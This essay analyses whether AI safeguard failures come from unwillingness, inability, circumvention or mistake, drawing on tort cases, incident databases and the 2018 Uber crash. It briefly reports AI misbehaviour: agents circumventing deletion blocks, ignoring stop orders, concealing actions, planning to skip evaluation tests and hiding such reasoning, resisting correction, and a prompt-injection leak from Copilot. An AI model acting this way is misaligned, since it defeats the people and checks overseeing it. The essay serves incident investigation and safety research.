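# Would not, could not, or got round: finding the cause when AI safeguards fail

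## Three explanations for a failed safeguard, and how to test them

AI developers use safeguards to prevent, detect or limit the harm their systems could do. Some safeguards are inside the model, as when a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others are in the software around it. A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks the dangerous ones. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a program from outside systems. The rest are organisational. Staff read logs, managers approve releases, and testers deliberately try to make a system fail, which is called red-teaming.

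When an AI system does harm, there are three possible explanations for why safeguards did not stop it. The developer may have chosen not to use an available safeguard, nothing known at the time may have been able to prevent the harm, or the system may have got round a safeguard that was running. People tend to use these explanations loosely, so they need precise definitions.

Unwillingness means that the developer or operator knew of the risk and had a workable safeguard available, but decided not to use it. An example is a landlord who knows that a building needs smoke alarms and can afford them, but leaves them out to save money.

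Inability means that no safeguard known at the time would have prevented the failure, or none would have done so without making the system impractical to offer. Nobody can forecast an earthquake to the day, so a mayor who doesn't evacuate the town the evening before one has not been negligent.

Circumvention means that a safeguard was in place and the AI system's own actions got round it. A dog that learns to lift the latch of a garden gate has circumvented the gate, even if it only wanted to reach the other side. If a burglar lifts the latch, a person has defeated the safeguard, which is a different kind of failure.

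These three leave out an ordinary fourth cause, which is mistake. The people responsible believed the safeguard was working, but it wasn't, because someone had made an error. For example, the landlord may have paid for the alarms and had them fitted without knowing that the electrician had wired them wrongly.

The difference between refusal and inability matters most for catastrophic risks, where the harm could reach whole societies and there may be no second chance to get the safeguards right. If a threat comes from refusal, somebody already knows how to reduce it, and the remaining task is to get them to act. When nobody yet knows how to prevent a threat, fines cannot supply the missing technique, so the only options are to find one or do without the system. Critch and Russell (2023) argue in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, that inventing methods for building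 safe AI is not enough if the people who build AI remain free to ignore them.

### Four questions, in order

An investigator can separate the causes by asking four things about a safeguard:

1. Did a workable safeguard exist at the time?
2. Was it in place, and if not, who decided that, knowing what?
3. If it was in place, did it fail by itself, through a human attacker or through the system's own actions?
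4. Would a known stronger safeguard have held?

The three explanations apply to one safeguard at a time. If a classifier, a sandbox and a human reviewer all failed in the same incident, the explanations need to be tested separately for each, and there is no reason to expect the same result every time.

People easily confuse whether a safeguard existed with whether anybody was using it. American courts had to separate the two questions in a case about tugboats. As H2O's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*, an entry in an online law casebook, recounts, two tugs were each towing three barges of coal when a storm sank the last barge of each tow. The captains would have gone into harbour if they had heard a weather report on the radio, but they had only their own private sets, which were broken, and the owner had supplied none. The trade had no custom of supplying radios, but a suitable set cost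 little and was reasonably reliable, according to the summary of the case by Casebriefs, a site for law students, and some tugs carried one. The owner lost, and the Second Circuit's judgment on appeal, *The Tj Hooper* (1932), states that there are "precautions so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their ..."

If no competitor used a given safeguard, that is some evidence about what was practical, but it doesn't settle the question, because it only shows what the industry usually did. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a safeguard was practical because researchers have demonstrated it. A technique that worked on a small model in a laboratory may not have been workable in a product with millions of users, and a technique published after the incident was not available before it. Whether a safeguard was practical depends on the date, so the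 answer should state one.

If the safeguard existed but was not in place, the investigator interviews the people involved and examines risk assessments, test results, messages and the record of who approved the release. Omitting a safeguard shows unwillingness only if the person responsible knew of the risk, and in a large organisation the person who knows is often not the person who decides. If an engineer's written warning never leaves the team, the executives who released the product did not choose to run that risk, though they may have chosen to run a company in which such warnings don't reach them. Once a warning has reached somebody with the authority to act, postponing the decision from one quarter to the next is itself a decision. Mistakes also tend to come to light at this point, because the people involved will honestly but wrongly say that the safeguard was in place.

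A safeguard that was in place can fail by itself, as when a safety classifier misses a kind of dangerous request that its developers never trained it on. A person can also defeat a safeguard with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. In prompt injection, a related trick, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. The model's actions do the damage in this case, but a human attacker supplied the instructions, so the failure counts as a person defeating a safeguard.

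The remaining explanation is circumvention, which means that the system's own actions got it past the safeguard, whatever the reason. One possible reason is reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The system may bypass a barrier, for example, if that is the easiest way to a high score. Another is misalignment, a tendency of the model to act against what its developers or users intend. Circumvention requires neither, but it does require a barrier to get past. If an engineer accidentally left a sandbox connected to the internet and the program inside used the connection, the engineer's mistake explains more of what happened than circumvention does.

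Distinguishing these explanations takes evidence that outsiders seldom have. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) study incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or a bank account. They trace each incident from design choices, through the conditions in which the agent was working, to the agent's own errors of understanding and decision. To test which of these causes mattered, they want investigators to have activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts or answers. They cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping some of the tests. But they also cite a finding that penalising a model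 for reasoning about such cheating can produce a model that hides it, so a chain of thought that reveals a plan to cheat is stronger evidence than one that appears innocent.

To find out whether a stronger safeguard would have held, we need to ask whether the harm would still have happened if one thing had been different. Courts have long used this counterfactual test. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had readjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank. Her attendant had left the evening before and not come back. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the judge, Learned Hand (1947), found that the lack of this safeguard made no difference to the collision but was decisive for the sinking. If the attendant had been aboard, the tug's men would have ignored any protest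 about the lines, and the barge would still have hit the tanker. But he would have gone below, found the damage and called for help, and two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat. The barge's owner therefore recovered all of the collision damage but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

Investigators can sometimes come close to rerunning an AI incident through a replay experiment. They run the model again through a recorded or rebuilt version of the incident with one condition changed, to see whether the outcome depended on it. Replays are better evidence than anyone's opinion about what the system would have done, but they have limits. The same model can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single replay proves little, and a rebuilt incident never exactly matches the original.

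Several causes can be true at once because the questions concern different things. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long programming task inside a sandbox. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and uses it to reach an outside server and copy data, which is circumvention. Unwillingness is also a cause, because six months earlier a manager who understood the danger rejected the security team's proposal for a stricter sandbox on the grounds that it would slow the work. Inability is another, because no known training method would have reliably stopped an agent that capable from trying. There was also a mistake, because an alarm on outgoing traffic had been off since a software update while everyone believed it was on.

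None of these statements competes with the others. Circumvention is an account of how a barrier fell, while unwillingness and inability are accounts of why no better barrier stood in its place. "The AI escaped" and "the company cut corners" can both be accurate descriptions of the same afternoon, and an investigator who stops at the escape hasn't yet asked about the stricter sandbox. (Some safety researchers, among them Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, would sooner study the properties of the whole system than look for a root cause at all.)

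Unwillingness and inability can't both be true of the same safeguard at the same moment, because a workable stricter sandbox was either available or not. The real disputes are about whether one was available, and most of them are about what counts as "workable", which is largely a question of money.

### When a precaution costs too much

Almost any harm from a product is preventable at some price, if only the price of withdrawing the product. A claim of inability is thus very often a claim about cost, and negligence law has a well-known way of thinking about cost. It comes from the same opinion about the *Anna C*. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty to guard against a barge breaking loose depends on three quantities: the probability that she will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving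 out a precaution when

B < P × L,

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm to expect without it. Hand put no figures into the formula, and what he went on to hold was modest. An attendant "must not be the bargee's prison"-er, as it were, and may go ashore at times, but in a crowded wartime harbour in January it was fair to require one on board during the working hours of daylight.

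 The prison in Hand's phrase was the barge itself: even a man who lived aboard had to be free to leave it.

A safeguard rarely removes a risk altogether, so the useful version of Hand's formula uses the drop in the probability of harm instead of the full probability. Suppose an AI developer could run a safeguard for $2 million a year, and that it would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $5 million a year to $1 million. Because that $4 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's $2 million cost, the formula calls for the safeguard. A developer that knew these numbers and left it out could not claim inability.

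The developer has to estimate these numbers. If the chance of harm was only 2% to begin with, the same safeguard saves $1 million a year, and by Hand's test the developer may leave it out. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the chance of an event that has never happened is 2% or 5%, and whether the omission was a fault depends on the answer. Estimation is even harder for catastrophic harms. Against a loss of $100 billion, a safeguard that lowers the yearly probability by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $10 million a year, but no record of past accidents would let anyone measure a change that small.

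The developer pays the $2 million for the safeguard, while most of the $100 million in harm may fall on strangers. If the developer expects to pay for only $20 million of the harm, the safeguard saves it $0.8 million a year, so leaving it out is profitable. A firm can do this arithmetic correctly, conclude that the safeguard is "too expensive", and still be unwilling in the sense used here.

However, a developer may be able to afford a safeguard that Hand's test does not require. If a safeguard costs $6 million and is expected to save $4 million, negligence law would not demand it. A developer earning $50 million from the product could still pay for it, so leaving it out is a choice, perhaps a sensible one. Cost makes a developer unable to add a safeguard only when paying for it would end the product. Even then, the developer could have chosen not to offer the product, so being unable to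 make it safe never fully explains why the developer released it.

### Where the distinction comes from

Scholars of regulation were debating whether violators "would not" or "could not" comply long before anyone applied those words to AI. In 1984 Robert Kagan and John Scholz drew on interviews with American inspectors and with managers at foundries, refineries, nursing homes and other businesses to describe three working theories of why firms break the law. Firms may calculate that breaking it is profitable, disagree with the rule on principle, or be incompetent. These theories suggest different styles of enforcement (deterrence, negotiation and education respectively), and Kagan and Scholz argued that enforcement based on only one theory backfires when the violation had another cause. They did not claim that their sample was representative. They also noted that managers who broke a rule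 purely for money may afterwards persuade themselves that it was unreasonable, so interviews may not reveal the real cause.

Calculation and principled disagreement are both forms of unwillingness. Incompetence is a looser category, which covers both the firm that cannot do better and the firm that has simply slipped up. The British psychologist James Reason studied slips of this second kind. In *Errors and violations on the roads* (1990), Reason, Manstead and colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they committed certain errors and violations. The answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age but errors did not, which suggests that they have different causes, and the researchers thought the two may need different remedies. The drivers were reporting on themselves, and the findings may not apply to companies, but they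 are a reason to treat mistakes as separate from unwillingness rather than as a milder form of it.

The sharpest dispute over incapacity and choice concerned treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom break a treaty in deliberate defiance. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the social and economic changes the treaty demands take time. Their best example of incapacity is the Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer. Four years after its signing, only about half the member states had fully met the duty to report their consumption of the chemicals concerned. Most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, which for the most part could not do so without technical help. Chayes and Chayes add that these factors are also legal defences, which a party can offer to excuse what would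 otherwise be a breach. This point carries over well to AI, where anyone told "we could not" has to judge it both as an explanation and as a defence.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states have a good record of complying with treaties because the treaties demand little. They compare this record to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which promises to make, and they avoid those they would be tempted to break. A developer that writes its own safety commitments can do the same. Downs and colleagues also questioned whether states that broke agreements were really unable to comply. Under a series of international fisheries agreements, monitoring the catch was costly and compliance was poor, but the main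 violators were often developed states that could have managed the monitoring if they had thought it in their interest.

Their account of oil tankers points to the same conclusion, though less clearly. From 1954 to 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit of oil. A new agreement then required owners to fit separate ballast tanks, and a ship without the right certificate could now be detained in port, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but almost all owners complied, even though they had seemed unable to obey the earlier, cheaper rule. However, it was also much easier to check for a tank than to catch a discharge at sea, so the case does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

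I find no general winner here

Chayes and Chayes hold that nobody can verify the general level of compliance. But the two articles together do offer a way to test a party's claim that it was unable to comply in a particular case, by looking at what the party managed once the incentives changed.

Critch and Russell applied a version of the distinction to AI. Their taxonomy is a decision tree based on whether a unified group of creators is accountable for a technology, whether that group expected it to have a major impact on society, whether they expected harm, and whether they intended it. Creators who expected a large benefit but did damage by mistake fall under "worse than expected". Those who anticipated harm and did not intend it, but let it happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence, fall under "willful indifference", which is close to unwillingness. Because the tree sorts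 harms by what people expected and intended, it has no separate branch for a system that gets round a working safeguard.

They illustrate willful indifference with a fictional company, X-corp, whose automated testing system discovers that it can win users by causing them problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has no adequate way to check whether its product benefits anyone, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them brings in an outside auditor. The testing system is too opaque to analyse, no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that no existing technology could do so. The auditor finds no fault. X-corp is unwilling to fix the system, and the inability to inspect it, whether real or just convenient, gives the company cover. Someone who read only the audit's conclusion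 would not learn about the unwillingness or the inability.

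## What AI incident databases record about causes

A catalogue of past incidents would be the obvious place to find out how common each cause is. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which is run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, and modelled on registries of aviation accidents and unsafe products. It opened in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

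Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it by hand. They accept an event if somebody alleges that an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did, and if the event would not have happened without the system. That last condition is a counterfactual test of the AI system as a whole, not of any safeguard. As Ezell and colleagues point out, the evidence comes from news articles, so an entry contains roughly what a journalist could find out.

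### Labels that outsiders can apply

Annotators label the entries using several classification schemes, on the theory that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. Two of the schemes deal with causes.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme covers technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for cases in which outsiders seldom know exactly what went wrong. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which news reports nearly always mention. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal to identify the technology the system probably used, and infers a likely technical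 failure from the goal, the technology and the labels on those incidents. The annotator marks each label "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (probable) and links it to the passage that supports it.

After Pittaras and McGregor had labeled their first 41 incidents, about an eighth of the database at the time, 51% of their labels were only "potential". Annotators also treat old labels as evidence about new cases, so a wrong guess early on can lead to wrong labels later.

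The most common "known" failure on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page is generalisation failure, where a system performs badly in conditions unlike those it learned from. It has 68 incidents, and the next most common, "unsafe exposure or access", has 47. Such labels can be too coarse even for technical purposes. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were attributed by annotators to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in what the system had learned. With internal records, an investigator might have traced the remarks to the company's instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

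The other scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. It was designed to classify risks that people had written about, not actual incidents. Annotators record which entity was the main cause, whether the harm was intentional (an expected result of pursuing some goal), and when it arose. Of the 988 incidents counted on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the main cause was the AI in 699 and a human in 281. The harm was unintentional in 560 and intentional in 416.

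The labels "Human" (281 incidents) and "AI" (699) do not correspond to unwillingness and circumvention. "Human" covers developers who choose poor training data as well as people who misuse a finished product, so it includes both a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool and the executive who released the tool without checks. "AI" means only that the harm arose from the system's own decisions or actions, which is true of any chatbot that invents a fact, even if there was no safeguard to get round. The recorded timing doesn't help either, because annotators date the harm rather than the decision behind it, and 97% of the incidents are classed as happening after release.

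The MIT scheme also sorts incidents by type of risk. Annotators attributed 253 of the 261 incidents under "AI safety, failures and limitations" to a lack of capability or robustness. The other eight fall under the group's remaining categories, which include systems pursuing their own goals against people's wishes. That category is the closest to circumvention in either scheme.

Neither scheme has a field for whether a workable safeguard existed at the time, or whether a stronger one would have worked. A label such as "unsafe exposure or access" may indicate that a control was missing, but annotators do not record who left it out or what that person knew. The schemes help somewhat to explain how a failure happened, since GMF lists technical faults and the MIT fields separate human causes from the AI's own actions. But the entries could be identical whether a developer had declined a known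 safeguard or had never heard of it.

### Could somebody have stopped it?

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, came closer to testing causes in a legal study of the same entries, *The Law of Stop* (2026). For each incident, he asked what, if anything, had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether stopping it would have been feasible. He is interested in who has the power to halt a harmful AI system.

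Perez began with the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026 and set 80 aside to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements personally or by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

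In 972 of those, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later apology, patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop, nor did withdrawing a product after the harm was complete. Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops: a company withdrew its product, an agency or court gave an order, or a provider cut off access. Built-in technical cut-offs accounted for only 32.

The 972 incidents without a stop divide into three groups:

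- In 340, a stop was available and nobody used it.
- In 506, the technology for a stop existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use.
- In 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution existed to review and suspend it. His examples of missing technology include a security robot that ran into a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016. He found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle.

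The balance between law and technology reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. In the table below, assistive systems are those that support a human decision.

| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
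| Assistive | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

This breakdown was exploratory, as Perez had not registered it as a prediction beforehand, and the agentic group is small. Of the 30 technical gaps in that group, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The reversal is therefore mostly about machines that could not detect a hazard in time, and is weak evidence about agents that write code or browse the web.

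Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted interruption. In 2022 a Cruise driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. In Perez's account, it resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. The Grok case is doubtful because Ezell and colleagues cite a statement from xAI that a change to the chatbot's standing instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. If that is right, the change explains the behaviour better than resistance does.

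Perez's figures are limited as evidence about causes because they record whether somebody could have stopped a system, which is a narrower question than whether somebody could have prevented the harm. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, and the crash killed the driver. Perez coded the crash as one in which the system had no stop and the technology for one did not yet exist. An investigator looking for causes would also want to know whether Tesla could have checked that the driver was watching the road, or limited where Autopilot would switch on. The coding does not cover these safeguards, which would have operated before the emergency.

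Missing legal authority means that nobody could compel the developer to stop, not that the developer was unwilling to. The developer may have refused, may not have known that anything was wrong, or may have lost control of the material once users had spread it.

The 340 unused stops look more promising, but a stop counted as available if *any* actor, such as a court, could have activated it. Perez also concedes that when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, a coder could reasonably call the stop either available or absent. The two models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule applied, he counted the stop as available, which worked against his own thesis. An operator who knows of a danger, can end it and chooses not to is about as clear a case of unwillingness as there could be, but the models had difficulty classifying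 such cases.

One coding rule has a large effect on the legal total. When people had spread AI-generated content such as deepfakes through online platforms, the rule made the gap a legal one, on the ground that what was missing was a duty to take the material down. Perez's coding instructions also state that reliable screening of such content in advance is not technically feasible, and he accepts that a reader who gave this more weight would call many of the gaps technical. Both models cited the rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. (Perez's own check is milder. He reversed only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the share fell to 68%.)

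The two models agreed about feasibility in only about 60% of incidents. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers commonly report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa for feasibility was 0.32, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41% of cases and that the models covered roughly a third of the distance from there to full agreement. They did better on what had stopped the system, with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.46. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, because chance agreement is then high. For example, two coders who each answered "no stop" at random four times out of five would agree 68% of the time.

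Perez checked whether the disputed cases explained his results. Among the 469 absent stops on which both models had agreed, the legal share was 83%, about the same as before. But two models can make the same error, and when he re-examined 24 cases on which they agreed, chosen because they were hard or important, he changed the coding of five. I trust the finding that harmful systems usually kept running far more than the division into legal and technical gaps.

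### Other counts, other culprits

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with a similar repository, AIAAIC. They kept the 499 incidents in which the system at fault was generative, producing text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded every incident by hand and talked through their disagreements. Most incidents involved failures of use, with malicious use prominent among them, and most of the harm fell on people who had not been using the system.

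Their coding rule partly explains the result. They looked for the technical or user issue that contributed most directly to the harm, and recorded more than one where several applied. The person who made a deepfake is nearly always closer to the harm than the company that decided not to block such requests. The codes include a failure of safety guardrails, but coders could use that code only if the public reports gave them reason to. Li and colleagues recommend more effort on public disclosure, AI literacy and careful regulation, which is sensible if users are the main problem but less so if the developer had left out a filter that would have stopped most of them.

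A much larger share of the blame falls on AI systems in the widely reported count of 698 cases of chatbots and agents disregarding instructions. The count comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, produced with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The paper looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it counted "scheming-related" incidents, a wider class that includes misaligned behaviour that was not covert.

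They collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, and was told to choose the lower score when unsure. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

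To score 5, an incident needed a transcript or screenshot that was better explained by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary error, although the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 would have left 30. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that submitted code to a widely used software project and published a blog post attacking the maintainer after he rejected it.

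The scoring was fairly consistent. On 52 test posts, agreement measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.70 between two human experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' consensus. But the experts and Claude were judging only what someone had chosen to post.

Some of the incidents fit the definition of circumvention well. In one, a system that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. In others, the only safeguard was an instruction. One agent with access to a user's email kept deleting messages after repeated orders to stop. Read-only access would probably have prevented this, so the missing safeguard explains the incident at least as much as the agent's behaviour does. The researchers also describe a case in which a person defeated a safeguard, when a stranger manipulated an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund into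 handing over about $270,000. They warn that the more severe harms, such as deleted databases, may have come from poor understanding of instructions rather than a misaligned goal.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cannot tell how much of the increase came from changes in the models and how much from more people using agents or reporting what the agents did.

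They found 698 incidents in five months, while Perez found two resisting systems in a database that goes back to 2003. The counts are compatible because resisting interruption is a much narrower category, and the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents found on X.

Evidence on whether a known safeguard would have held is rarer, but *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped its task and took some step to conceal what it had done. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so the compilers conclude that routine monitoring could have caught every one. Their conclusion is about detection, and catching an agent afterwards does not always undo the damage.

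### How reporting distorts the count

News outlets favour events that are new, emotional or visibly harmful, such as a deepfake of a politician. They usually don't cover an agent that corrupts a company's files, and the company has good reason to keep quiet about it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that both developers and users report too little. Harms that build up gradually, such as artists losing work, have no single date to record as an incident. When a safeguard works, there is usually nothing to report, so safeguards in general look worse than they are.

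Collecting posts from X replaces these biases with others. Its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the posts probably over-represent coding agents and under-represent systems used in hospitals or schools. Professionals bound by confidentiality cannot post their transcripts.

When a catalogue relies on developers' own disclosures, companies that disclose less can look safer. Of the 44 cases in the agent catalogue, 21 came from documents that Anthropic had published about its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 came from the compilers' own tests, and companies shared the last 2 anonymously. Because the counts depend on what each company published, they do not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

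Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news stories. It lists the whole study of 698 incidents as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether repeated failures of one model are one incident or many. None of these collections records how often systems ran without incident, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate.

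The most serious difficulty in counting causes is that some are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Malicious use often leaves a public trace, such as the fake video itself. Circumvention leaves traces in logs held by the developer or the user. When a company decides against a safeguard, the evidence is typically in meetings or internal messages, which outsiders learn about only if an employee talks or a court orders disclosure. A mistake can look like any of these until the company explains what happened. Public databases would therefore contain few cases of companies deciding against a safeguard, even if such decisions were common.

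### The records that are missing

Ezell and colleagues developed their framework because public databases lack the records needed to analyse agent incidents. They call an agent's own errors "cognitive", but mean only visible failures and do not assume that agents think like people.

Ezell and colleagues try the framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Outside researchers discovered that hidden instructions in an email could lead Copilot to disclose confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public advisories establish that the software around the model neither filtered out the malicious input nor caught the harmful output, but not whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. To determine that, Ezell and colleagues would need logs of what Copilot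 read and produced, the model's reasoning traces, and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. The change history would also show which defences existed on a given date.

Such records may not last long. In 2025 Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation begins.

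Even full access to the records does not guarantee finding the cause. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined badly.

Technical logs would also not record a decision to decline a safeguard. Sidhu and colleagues list the relevant organisational records: documented safeguards, registers of the risks the organisation had assumed, oversight structures, and the routes by which staff escalated concerns and managers gave approval. With these, an investigator could tell whether a safeguard was rejected or never considered. Some of these records may reach regulators under new reporting laws, but Perez notes that the regimes in California, New York and the European Union do not provide for publishing incident reports, so the editors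 of a public database would still not see them.

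## Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018: emergency braking that was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

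The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated this crash, so outsiders have records that they lack for most AI incidents. The board is an independent federal agency with a legal mandate to find the causes of transport accidents, and some people want a similar body for AI companies. Its investigators had the car's sensor data, video of the operator, her streaming records and Uber's internal policies, and they interviewed staff. They do not assign blame, and American law keeps their reports out of civil suits for damages. This section relies mainly on their final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

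### The last six seconds

The car was doing 44 mph on a dry, lit road when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet away. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
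| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no recorded movement. It then predicted each object's path from its label alone, predicting that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still.

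A correct label would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross in other places. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road.

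The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and searched for a way round it. The operator could take over during that second, but she got no alert. If a collision was still coming after that, the software braked hard only if doing so would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The alarm therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

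The one-second delay attracted much of the attention, but removing it alone would probably have changed little. An engineer, Dr Humphreys, quoted in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, estimated that emergency braking could have cut the car's speed from 43 to 24 mph. Uber's software could not brake that sharply. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³ for 1.2 seconds, the car loses

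½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s,

or about 8 mph, and hits her at roughly 35 mph. To save her, the software needed either to brake much more sharply or to work out several seconds earlier where she was going.

### Three safeguards Uber gave up

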